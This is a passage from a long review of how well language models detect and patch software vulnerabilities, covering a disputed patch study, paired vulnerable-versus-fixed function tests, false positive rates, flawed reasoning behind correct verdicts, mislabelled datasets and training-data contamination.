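Similarly, for the browser flaw, 38.5% to 41.9% of the patches that followed the right overall design moved the vulnerability to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders accepted many of these patches as clean.

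The researchers described these failures in the paper but left the headline figures unchanged. Ottenheimer is right that readers of the summary needed to know about them. The revised post still omits the 65.9% agreement rate and the kernel errors. The errors found so far suggest that the models did somewhat worse than 1Password reported.

### Is 26% worse than a human programmer?

The study didn't have programmers fix the same six flaws, so it can't show how human fixes would compare. Ottenheimer called this a central weakness and pointed to two cases in which the first human fix was defective. One was the kernel fix with the off-by-one error. In the other, the maintainers of a web server replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own, and their version let a client crash the program.

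Two cases are too few to calculate a human failure rate, but they show that developers' fixes, like the developers' tests discussed earlier, are an imperfect standard for judging patches.

The importance of the missing human baseline depends on the claim. A team deciding whether to apply a model's patches without review can do without one, because a failure rate above 50% is too high however often people fail. But a team deciding whether a model or a programmer should write the first draft has to compare the two. The researchers' argument that reviewing bad patches wastes experts' time also requires that comparison, and they had no measurements to support it.

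Trail of Bits published data on the quality of human and agent patches from its consulting work and from Patch the Planet. The data can help, but the firm sells security reviews and promotes Patch the Planet.

### Did the researchers overlook earlier work?

Hussain instead criticized the paper's coverage of earlier research. The paper claimed that there was "very little prior work" on its subject, cited 19 sources, most of them corporate blog posts, and omitted Meta's AutoPatchBench. Hussain also listed a figure caption that refers to missing asterisks, an arithmetic slip, and the use of "peer review" for comments from three industry colleagues.

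The claim about prior work is wrong, because researchers had been publishing repair tests since 2021. This doesn't change the counts in the released data, but it does mean that the study's team presented a familiar pattern as more surprising than it was and missed published advice on common mistakes in this kind of study.

Hussain asked for a correction or retraction but didn't offer an alternative success rate, arguing that a critic can show that a claim is unsupported without knowing the right answer.

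### What changed in October?

The revision narrowed the claim but kept the results. The table compares the August paper with the revised title, as Yamashita gives it, and with 1Password's revised post.

| | August 2026 | After 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject in the paper's title | "Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches" | "LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities" |
| Stated hypothesis | Models would fail to fix the flaw or add a new one in more than 30% of cases | Models would produce clean fixes in more than 67% of cases |
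| Clean fixes | 26.0% | 26.0% |

The new title addresses much of the criticism by stating the two conditions that headlines had left out. The revised post also mentions in its first paragraph that the prompts were of mixed quality, and it notes that results varied widely between flaws.

The change of hypothesis is harder to defend. In August, the researchers wrote that they had expected a failure rate above 30%, which the result confirmed. In the revised post, they wrote that they had expected a success rate above 67%, which the result contradicted. The measure changed too, because a patch that fixed the flaw but altered other behaviour didn't count as a failure in August and doesn't count as a success under the new wording. A hypothesis is useful because researchers commit to it before they see the data, so it should not change afterwards. The outcome rates don't depend on either version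 of the hypothesis.

A note on the revised post says, without giving a reason, that Hoodlet is an author of the August paper but not of the October updates.

### How far do results from six vulnerabilities generalise?

The 6,080 graded patches cover only six vulnerabilities. More attempts at the same flaw make the measured success rate for that flaw more precise but add little information about other flaws. By Trail of Bits' count, the share of clean fixes ranged from 3% for the hardest flaw to 60% for the easiest.

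With only six flaws, including or leaving out one can shift the average considerably. If all six contributed about equally, leaving out the easiest would lower the overall rate from 26% to about 19%, and leaving out the hardest would raise it to about 31%. A different set of six could easily have produced a result outside that range.

The researchers also picked the flaws because their fixes were complicated. Many security fixes change only a few lines in one place, and Wei and colleagues found that models succeed far more often on those. CyberScoop nevertheless reported that generative AI is more likely to leave a program exploitable or add new bugs than to close a vulnerability. That was true of these six flaws under this mixture of prompts, but the study didn't test flaws with simpler fixes.

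The 31% result with correct guidance is the most useful figure for a team with a similar problem. The objection about misleading prompts doesn't apply to it, and the known grading errors suggest that it is, if anything, too high. But it depends on default settings and may include attempts without testing, so a well-equipped agent could do better. A team using these two models with default settings on a serious, newly disclosed flaw whose fix spans several parts of a program should expect most first patches to need more work, even when the team has diagnosed the cause correctly.

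## Can a model tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version?

The repair tests described so far start from code that contains a flaw, but a model that reviews new code must also recognise safe code. Paired tests measure both abilities by showing the model a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after its developers fixed it. The model should flag only the first. General-purpose models given only the function usually judge both versions correctly in less than a quarter of the pairs.

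### Four outcomes for each pair

The two versions are often nearly identical. The fix to `get_value`, for example, adds only `index >= 0 &&`. A model that flags any C code with raw arrays will flag both versions and get no credit for the pair.

PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from security fixes, introduced this form of test. Each pair has four possible outcomes. The last column of the table gives the chance of each for a model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability *p*.

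| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Chance if the model ignores the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flagged | Cleared | *p*(1 − *p*) |
| Both flagged | Flagged | Flagged | *p*² |
| Both cleared | Cleared | Cleared | (1 − *p*)² |
| Reversed | Cleared | Flagged | *p*(1 − *p*) |

The usual score is the share of correct pairs, which *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) calls pairwise accuracy. A model that flags everything (*p* = 1) scores zero, because every pair is "both flagged". Its F1 is still 0.67, the same as in the earlier example of a program that always answered "vulnerable".

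A model that ignores the code and flags a fraction *p* of functions has a recall of *p* and, because half of the functions are vulnerable, a precision of 0.5. Its F1 is therefore 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*), which rises as it flags more functions, from 0.50 when it flags half of them to 0.64 when it flags 90%.

Guessing can also inflate the pair score. A coin toss (*p* = 0.5) gets 25% of pairs right and another 25% backwards. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives a net score that averages zero for any model that ignores the code. This net score equals recall minus the false positive rate on the fixed functions.

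### How closely does F1 follow the flag rate?

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), of the company Striga, compared these measures on identical model outputs in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They tested seven models on five published sets of C and C++ pairs and on a sixth set they assembled. They also ran 61 smaller open models on the sixth set. The prompt asked for a verdict on the first line and then a short justification. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

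The table shows the results for 1,000 pairs from the sixth set.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6 | 0.66 |
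| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 and Qwen3-Coder the lowest, yet they got almost the same number of pairs right. The main difference is that GPT-5.2 flagged far more code, including 84% of the fixed functions.

The same pattern held across all 42 combinations of model and test set. F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, where +1 would mean identical rankings. Its rank correlation with the share of correct pairs was only +0.16, which is compatible with no relationship.

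Older results look similar. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that on the JitVul dataset, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66% with a plain prompt but got only 1% of pairs right. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on three balanced datasets. Its F1 was 61% to 63%, but its accuracy was 51% to 52%, barely better than guessing.

The title of Cichoń and Dmitruk's paper slightly overstates their findings, since a tendency to flag code is also a property of a model. They used only one prompt, so it is unclear how much of that tendency came from the prompt's wording. But their data strongly support the narrower point that F1 on balanced data is a poor measure of whether a model can tell a vulnerable function from its fixed version.

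They also checked whether the scoring method or the output limit could explain the low pair scores. Having another model read each analysis, instead of relying on the verdict line, changed the median score by 0.1 percentage points. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens increased its score by 2.2 points on a sample of 90 pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was so close to zero that the model may have had no ability to tell the versions apart. 64 of the 68 gave both versions the same verdict more often than independent guesses would. The verdict seems to depend mostly on the code that both versions share, and the fix seldom changes it.

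Pair scores can mislead when a model reverses many pairs. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but also reversed nearly six times as many, so Opus has the better net score. Opus also solved 57% of the repair tasks in PatchBench, where it had a crash report and could run the program. A low pair score is therefore evidence that a model is weak at judging functions by reading them, and doesn't mean it is equally weak with tools.

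The models may contain more relevant information than their verdicts reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick the vulnerable version of each pair. On pairs of similar length, the probe was right 78% of the time for the median model. The written verdicts of six models, scored in a comparable way, were right 50% to 57% of the time. But the probe's accuracy fell to 55% on pairs where the fix had removed code. It may have learned to associate added code with fixes, which helps sort pairs without identifying the flaw.

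All these scores are limited because some labels in the datasets are wrong, most of the pairs were public before the models were trained, and nobody measured how well people do on the same pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one much better result, 64% on PrimeVul's pairs, from a group of agents that first worked out how the code was supposed to behave.

### How often do models flag safe code?

Two other studies from 2026 measured false positive rates on individual samples. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 2,740 Java programs, 1,325 of them safe, from a benchmark by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict and a CWE number.

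| Model | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 76.3% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 100% | 99.4% | 0.68 |

Llama labeled eight of the 1,325 safe programs as safe. Its F1 of 0.68 was the same as a script would get by flagging every program as vulnerable. Qwen had a lower F1, even though it could tell some of the safe and vulnerable programs apart.

Qwen's errors varied with the type of weakness. It flagged as vulnerable 99% of the safe programs in the SQL injection group and all of them in the system command injection group. For insecure cookies, it raised no false alarms but found only 8% of the real flaws. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model flags code it associates with a well-known vulnerability, such as a database query, whether or not the program handles the input safely.

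These two models have 8 billion parameters each and are far less capable than frontier models. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues tested six stronger models in May 2026 on 150 samples of C, Java and Python code, 78 vulnerable and 72 safe (*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, 2026). A model got credit for finding a flaw only if it named the exact CWE type.

| Model | Flaws found (of 78) | Safe samples flagged (of 72) | False positive rate |
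|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 | 9.7% |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% |

Dahiya and colleagues summarise the frontier models' false positive rates as 10% to 50%, but their results range from 15% to 46%. They conclude that security work needs specialised models, and they have a clear interest in saying so because they built the specialised model at the top of the table. That model raised four fewer false alarms than Codex 5.3 and found two more flaws, a difference that could easily be chance in a test of this size. They also ran GPT-5.4 without its reasoning mode, so it can probably do better than its result here.

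The general-purpose models' rates are still much lower than those in the paired test, where Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 55% of the fixed functions. The models, prompts and code all differ, so the cause is uncertain. One likely reason is that a newly fixed function looks much more like a vulnerable one than most safe code does.

### What would these rates mean in a real project?

In the earlier example, 5% of the functions were vulnerable, and a false positive rate of 10% was enough to make most warnings false. Suppose a larger project has 10,000 functions, of which only 1% are vulnerable, and a model again finds 80% of the flaws. It reports 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions, and any of the other 9,900 functions it flags are false alarms.

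| False positive rate | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80 | 2,970 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |

With a 30% false positive rate, a reviewer would read about 38 reports for each real flaw. At ten minutes per report, checking the whole list would take more than 500 hours. For half of the reports to describe real flaws, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.8%, far below any rate in the table of frontier models.

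The 1% share is an assumption, and a mature project may have far fewer vulnerable functions, which would lower precision further. But real projects also contain many short, simple functions that a model may recognize as safe more reliably than it does test samples. Tools can also filter reports before a person sees them, for example by having an agent try to trigger the suspected flaw.

### Do correct verdicts come with the right reason?

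To fix a flaw, a developer needs to know where it is and what causes it. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a C function as vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause. The flaw was a call to the text-copying function `strncpy` that could read past the end of its source. The model attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who relied on this diagnosis would have left the flaw in place.

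Lu and colleagues measured how often models reach a correct verdict with the wrong reasoning. They gave ten models the vulnerable and fixed code for 114 known vulnerabilities. GPT-5 then compared each model's stated cause with a reference explanation, and the researchers found few errors in a sample of 400 comparisons they checked by hand. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, including those on fixed code, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong reasoning.

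Naming the type of weakness in the prompt reduced the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasoning from 34.6% to 26.1%. But someone searching unfamiliar code for flaws of any kind wouldn't know which type to name.

Most of the ten models are now old, but Hu, Ahir and colleagues reported a similar problem in newer models in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (October 2026). Two security experts read these models' answers on 64 pairs in which the original function used memory after releasing it.

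| Model | Correct verdicts | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs with both versions flagged | Vulnerable functions with the right type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 49% | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 33% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 46% | 42% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 74% | 58% | 3% |

These figures imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions but named the right type of flaw in only 16%. The other warnings may have described real problems in some cases, but they wouldn't have led a developer to the known flaw.

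The experts also found claims that the code did not support. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a known vulnerability or fix, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. It also classified a Linux kernel function as not vulnerable on the grounds that other code always calls it with a valid value, but nothing in the prompt showed whether that was true.

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues had six models fill in a structured record of their reasoning, covering which variables matter, when the code releases memory, and which path leads to the error. Software then compared most parts of each record with the code. Mistakes were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with wrong ones. For instance, 39% of the records in each group misdescribed a change in the state of memory or another resource. Some of these mistakes may be gaps in the record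 that didn't affect the model's conclusion, so the rates aren't directly comparable with Lu and colleagues' 30%.

All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions out of 1,468, while only 37 real vulnerabilities were missed by all six. Relying on agreement among the models would therefore not remove these false alarms.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports much better explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified and explained 93.6% of the flaws in a hand-scored sample. However, every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always looked for the most likely flaw and never called a function safe would do well. The test also doesn't show what explanations the model would invent for safe code. The F1 scores of up to 0.99 are uninformative because a model can't raise a false alarm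 when there is no safe code.

### Can anyone judge a function on its own?

Some researchers object that many functions in these tests are like `get_value`, which even an expert can't judge without the rest of the program. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, describe a function that stores a message's length in a variable too small for messages over 64 KB. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The developers fixed this by using a larger type.

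When given only the fixed function, GPT-4o still called it vulnerable because the call to `erealloc`, which reserves the memory, might fail and return a null pointer. That would be a sensible concern with the standard function `realloc`, but this project's `erealloc` stops the whole program if it fails, so the problem can't occur. The test counted the verdict as wrong, although the function alone doesn't show how `erealloc` behaves.

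Missing context can hide real flaws too. Developers of the database MariaDB fixed a crash by changing `return true;` to `return used_tables() == 0;` in a function that reports whether an expression is constant. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that the old line looks harmless unless the reader knows how another part of the database uses the function's result. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux function that uses the result of another function without checking that it isn't empty. The small model Qwen3-4B classified the code as safe when it was given only the first function, but found the flaw when it was also given the function that could return the empty result.

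Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this problem is worse for some types of flaw than others. When checking for resources that a program never releases, the models flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions but also 73% of the safe ones. The release may happen in a different function, so its absence from the code shown to the model is weak evidence of a flaw.

#### What happens when models see more code?

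Extra code sometimes helps, but simply adding it to the prompt is unreliable. Li, Xu and colleagues supplied called functions and type declarations for 2,000 pairs and tested 13 models. The best, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy. The researchers put the share of fixed functions wrongly flagged as vulnerable at about 10%. Accuracy on pairs is the average of the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of fixed functions cleared, so if both figures describe the same model, it found only about 44% of the vulnerabilities ((44 + 90) / 2 = 67).

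The 10% also can't be compared with the false positive rates above, because the researchers counted a warning about the fixed code as a false alarm only if it concerned the flaw that the developers had fixed. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model understands the fix, but a developer would still have to read the other warnings.

Lira and colleagues compared scores for the same functions with and without context. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 74% of the vulnerable functions when given them alone and 54% when also given the functions they call. GPT-5 Mini's rate fell from 88% to 77% when it was also given the functions that call them. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Because the test contained no safe functions, it can't show whether the two GPT models became worse at detection or just less likely to flag any function.

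Li, Zhang and colleagues included safe code, but they tested raw context on two small, specially trained models. Adding callers, called functions and global variables lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. These models could read only 1,024 tokens, so the result may not apply to current general-purpose models. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 select the most relevant context and trained a larger model to reason about it. Accuracy on PrimeVul rose to 68%, compared with 57% for the better of the small models without context. Some of that gain comes from the larger model and its training, so it doesn't show how context affects a zero-shot model.

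Relevant context made a larger difference in *Antaeus* (2026), which presents a tool for finding logic flaws. With Claude Opus 4.7, the tool found 20 known vulnerabilities. It found 13 without the added information about each function's immediate surroundings, and 11 without the information about the wider project.

But missing context can't explain all the failures. Lu and colleagues supplied callers, called functions, type definitions and global variables, but even the best models reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs.

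Agents can look up the code they need instead of receiving a fixed selection. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), agents that fetched callers and called functions on demand got more JitVul pairs right than models without tools. The models without tools often had higher F1 scores, so comparing F1 alone would often have favoured the approach that was worse at telling the two versions apart.

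## How far can the vulnerability datasets be trusted?

Every detection score depends on labels that mark code as vulnerable or safe. Researchers checked labels by hand in two of the most widely used datasets, Devign and BigVul, and found that more than half of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong. Newer datasets are cleaner, but most still consist of isolated functions from public projects. An expert often can't confirm a label from the function alone, and because the code is public, a model may have seen the flaw and its fix in training.

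### How a bug fix becomes a set of labels

Hand-labelling hundreds of thousands of functions would cost too much, so most large datasets take their labels from commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fixed a CVE. When a commit changed a function, the dataset's developers label the old version vulnerable and the new version safe. They also label all unchanged functions safe.

The invented commit below fixes `get_value`. It removes the lines marked with a minus and adds those marked with a plus.

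```diff
 int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
-    if (index < len) {
+    if (index >= 0 && index < len) {
         return array[index];
     }
-    return -1;
+    return NOT_FOUND;
 }

 void show_price(int *prices, int len, int item) {
     int price = get_value(prices, len, item);
-    if (price == -1) {
+    if (price == NOT_FOUND) {
         puts("no such item");
     }
 }

 void print_help(void) {
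-    puts("usage: shop ITEM");
+    puts("Usage: shop ITEM");
 }
```

Only `get_value` contained the flaw. The developer edited `show_price` to match the new return value and capitalized a "u" in `print_help`. The shortcut labels the old versions of all three functions as vulnerable. A model that correctly judges the old `print_help` safe loses a point, and it would have to treat the lower-case "u" as a security flaw to get both the old and new versions right.

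### How many labels are wrong?

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, had three people check samples of 50 "vulnerable" functions. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 from each of three datasets. The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each team judged correct. Ding and colleagues took their figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's developers.

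| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47% |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% |
| SVEN (labelled by hand) | 94% | not checked |

The auditors disagree partly because they define a correct label differently. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) reports that 20% to 71% of vulnerability labels in real-world datasets were inaccurate, with Devign at the low end. Risse and colleagues note that this audit also counted labels on safe functions, which are more often right, and treated a function as vulnerable if it called a vulnerable one. Under that rule, the label on `show_price` would be correct.

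Risse and colleagues also recorded why labels were wrong. In BigVul, 48% of the wrong labels were on functions that developers had edited to fit the fix, like `show_price`, and 31% were on functions with unrelated edits, like `print_help`. The remaining 21% came from commits that hadn't fixed a security flaw. Such commits accounted for 54% of the wrong labels in Devign, whose creators had found commits by searching their descriptions for keywords.

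Careful labelling by hand avoids most of these errors but limits the size of a dataset. SVEN has only about 1,600 functions and covers nine types of weakness.

### Copies, dates and projects

Researchers usually train a specialised detector on one part of a dataset and test it on another. If the same function appears in both parts, the detector can memorise the answer. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions had exact copies in its training part. In another dataset, CVEfixes, the figure was 18.9%.

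A random split also mixes older and newer code, so the training set may contain the fixed version of a function whose vulnerable version is in the test set. It may also contain other functions that the same commit fixed in the same way.

In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) split one set of Java code into training and test data in several ways to measure how the split changes scores. The small code model UniXcoder had an F1 of 0.45 with a random split, 0.30 when no project appeared in both parts, and 0.17 when it was trained on CVEs from before 2023 and tested on later ones. The effect varied between models. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's F1 fell from 0.34 to 0.06 on unfamiliar projects but dropped very little on later CVEs.

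A zero-shot model doesn't train on a dataset's training set, so a poor split between training and test data can't inflate its score in this way. But a poor split can make a specialised detector look better than a general model when the detector has only memorised more of the test data.

### Clues that have nothing to do with security

Artificial test suites can reveal the answer in other ways. Juliet, a standard suite for testing static analysers, has more than 80,000 cases, with file names that begin with labels such as `CWE89_SQL_Injection`. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, point out that a model can read the type of weakness from the name without looking at the code.

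They make the same complaint about the OWASP Benchmark, but one direct test found no such effect. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes giving three models only the names of the benchmark's cases, such as `BenchmarkTest00171`, and asking which were vulnerable. The models were right 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appeared in a function. It reached an F1 of 86% on BigVul, where the best published detector had 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best had 68%. A classifier that ignores word order can't follow an unsafe value through a program, so high scores on these two datasets are poor evidence that a detector identifies vulnerabilities from what the code does.

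The word-count classifier did less well on DiverseVul, where it had an F1 of 11%, compared with 48% for the best detector. It learned its clues from each dataset's training split, so the experiment doesn't show that zero-shot models rely on them.

### How often does the label depend on other code?

Risse and colleagues checked 300 functions and found that 151 really were vulnerable, but none of those 151 could be identified as vulnerable with certainty from its own code. Whether each was vulnerable depended on something outside the function, usually the values passed to it or the behaviour of a function it calls.

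The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable, and they succeeded for 82. This second result is weaker evidence against the datasets, because many C functions fail if a caller passes them an invalid pointer, and nobody expects a function to be safe in every imaginable program. Still, in 88% of the 81 detection papers they surveyed from 2020 to 2024, the task was to judge single functions.

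### What happened when PrimeVul cleaned the data

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to remove several of these faults. They merged four datasets and deleted copies, including those that differed only in spacing. They then labelled a function as vulnerable only if it met one of these conditions:

- It was the only function that the fix changed.
- The CVE's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database named the function.
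- The entry named the file, and the fix changed no other function in it.

The invented commit fails the first condition because it changes three functions. PrimeVul would include `get_value` if the CVE entry named it, and would not label the other two as vulnerable.

The resulting dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. The training set contains the oldest commits and the test set the newest. Hand checks found that 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those based on the database were correct.

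The researchers then compared the F1 of five models on BigVul and PrimeVul.

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3% | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| UniXcoder | 65.5% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| CodeT5 | 64.9% | 5.8% | 19.7% |
| CodeBERT | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% |

The collapse in performance did not show up in accuracy. StarCoder2 correctly classified 96.2% of the functions in BigVul and 97.1% of those in PrimeVul, because nearly all functions in both datasets are safe.

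Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul's test set (2.7%) than in BigVul (4.5%), which lowers F1 even for an equally good detector. But this explains only a small part of the drop in F1. A detector with 68% precision and recall on BigVul would still have an F1 of about 61% on PrimeVul if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

The comparison can't separate the effects of better labels, fewer copies and newer code, since all three changed at once. PrimeVul's rules also favour flaws with a small, local fix, so it isn't a representative sample of vulnerabilities. All five models were specialised detectors, but Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which did no better than guessing on PrimeVul's pairs when asked to reason step by step.

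### What the 2026 review found

More recent datasets have many of the same faults. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 1,522 papers for *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* and read 111 of them closely, including 93 that contributed a dataset.

Of the 41 datasets made up of code samples, 20 took their flaws from real projects or CVEs, but only three kept each sample in the form in which it runs, and only two did both. Only one dataset met the researchers' full standard for realism, and it contains whole smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The rest consist of pieces cut from larger programs or of code with artificial flaws.

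Copied test items were a relevant problem for 90 datasets, and 49 of those didn't address it. Another five used a random split without removing duplicates, so 54 had no effective protection.

Nong and colleagues found independently checked labels in 23 of the 24 datasets that include a test or exploit demonstrating each flaw, compared with 14 of the 36 code-sample datasets they could assess. Part of this difference comes from the definition, since a successful exploit counts as a check. Such datasets are also hard to build. VulnRepairEval examined 448 CVEs to obtain 23 working cases, and one study that the review cites found no public exploit for 78.9% of CVEs.

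Independently checked labels can still be wrong. The review classifies Devign's labels as "verified" because four security researchers spent 600 hours on them. Yet Ding and colleagues accepted only 24% of the labels, partly because Devign's team had reviewed commits and then labelled every changed function as vulnerable.

The review also cites an audit in which, for one CVE in six, the root cause behind the fix could not be recovered from the code supplied. Risse and colleagues reported 100%, but they asked the stricter question of whether a reader could be certain about a single function without seeing anything else.

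Nong and colleagues chose the 111 papers to include influential and unusual work, so these shares describe the selected datasets, not the whole field.

### Have the models already seen the answers?

Contamination is a separate problem from wrong labels. A public CVE usually comes with a description and a published fix, both of which may be in a model's training data. Researchers who have that data can search it, as Pearce and colleagues did when they found the fix for EF01. The makers of most leading models don't disclose their data, so outside researchers have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

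One way to check whether a model has seen the test text before is to measure how well it predicts that text, since familiar text should be easier to predict. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that this signal is often weak in modern models. Another way is to withhold the code and check whether the model can still give the right answer, as in the file-name test above. That test found no memorised labels, but a model could still recognise the code itself.

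The most common method compares flaws published before and after a model's training. The results for detection are surprisingly consistent:

- Szolnoki and Antal found that GPT-4o's F1 was 0.49 on their whole sample and 0.53 on CVEs published after its training data ended. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.44 to 0.48. They write that all four of their strongest models improved, but their own results show a slight fall for DeepSeek-v3.
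- Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested eight models on Linux kernel code. The average score was 44.3% on flaws from before 2025 and 44.7% on flaws from 2025.
- Hu and colleagues saw no significant difference in reasoning errors between public datasets and CVEs published after the models' training.

None of these comparisons rules out contamination. The newer flaws may be easier, which is how Szolnoki and Antal explain their result. Most models Zibaeirad and Vieira tested are small, and larger models memorise more.

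There is also evidence that exposure to test tasks during training can raise a model's scores. Korda and Evron cite an analysis of general programming tests in which models passed leaked tasks up to 4.9 times as often as tasks that had not leaked. Nong and colleagues cite work in which models did well on public vulnerability benchmarks but much worse on flaws from after their training.

Contamination is probably a greater risk in repair tests than in detection tests, because a published fix is the answer to a repair task, whereas a CVE description seldom labels individual functions. A model that remembers the CVE may even lose points in a detection test where the dataset's label is wrong. Zibaeirad and Vieira found that 84% of the samples that looked contaminated gave a model nothing useful to memorise, often because the vulnerable function was missing from the other dataset.

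### What would keep the answers hidden?

The simplest remedy is to test a model on flaws disclosed after its training, but such a test soon goes out of date. In one test set of 12,139 Java methods, Szolnoki and Antal counted 1,516 that GPT-4o might have seen. Claude Sonnet 4, whose training data ended 17 months later, might have seen 7,194. Each new model needs a new test, so its score can't be compared directly with those of older models.

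Researchers can reuse old flaws by rewriting the code, as PatchBench does. But they have to confirm that the rewritten program still behaves the same way, and a model may still recognise the underlying mistake.

A private test keeps the answers off the web, but outsiders can't check its labels, which is a serious drawback because public labels have often been wrong. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can reach training data indirectly.

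*RealVuln* (2026) describes an easier but partial safeguard. Its 26 public projects are probably in the models' training data, so the test includes 120 pieces of safe code that look suspicious. Remembering that a file contains a flaw doesn't help a model recognize the safe code in the same file, though remembering exactly where the flaw is could.

Korda and Evron reject standard suites as the main test. They argue that Juliet, the OWASP Benchmark and many public CVEs are probably in the training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. They instead ran their own tool, OpenAnt, on widely used software to look for unreported flaws.

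A confirmed new flaw is strong evidence that a tool can find something it hasn't memorised. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in a real project, so searching for new ones can't measure recall. Korda and Evron work for Knostic, which makes OpenAnt, and they acknowledge that the tool isn't designed for many of the logic errors in CVE datasets. Testing it on new flaws therefore also avoids a comparison in which it would probably do badly.

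### Scoring the cause instead of the label

In *ChainVul*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the scoring. In one of their examples, a function in an email and news program requests memory for a list of messages. If the list is empty, a helper function returns a null pointer, meaning there is no memory to use. The first function uses the pointer anyway and crashes.

In the correct explanation, the helper returns a null pointer, which the first function stores and then uses. Sun and colleagues call this sequence a root cause chain. The first function could also crash because of a different pointer. A model that reported only that second problem would get full credit on a yes-or-no test, or on one that checked the function's name and the type of flaw.

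In ChainVul, a report counts only if it cites every essential line and correctly describes each step of the chain. The researchers used GPT-5.3-codex and a static analyser to extract chains for 1,000 CVEs. In a manual check of 100, the chains contained 87.8% of the essential lines on average, and 98 correctly described the conditions for the flaw.

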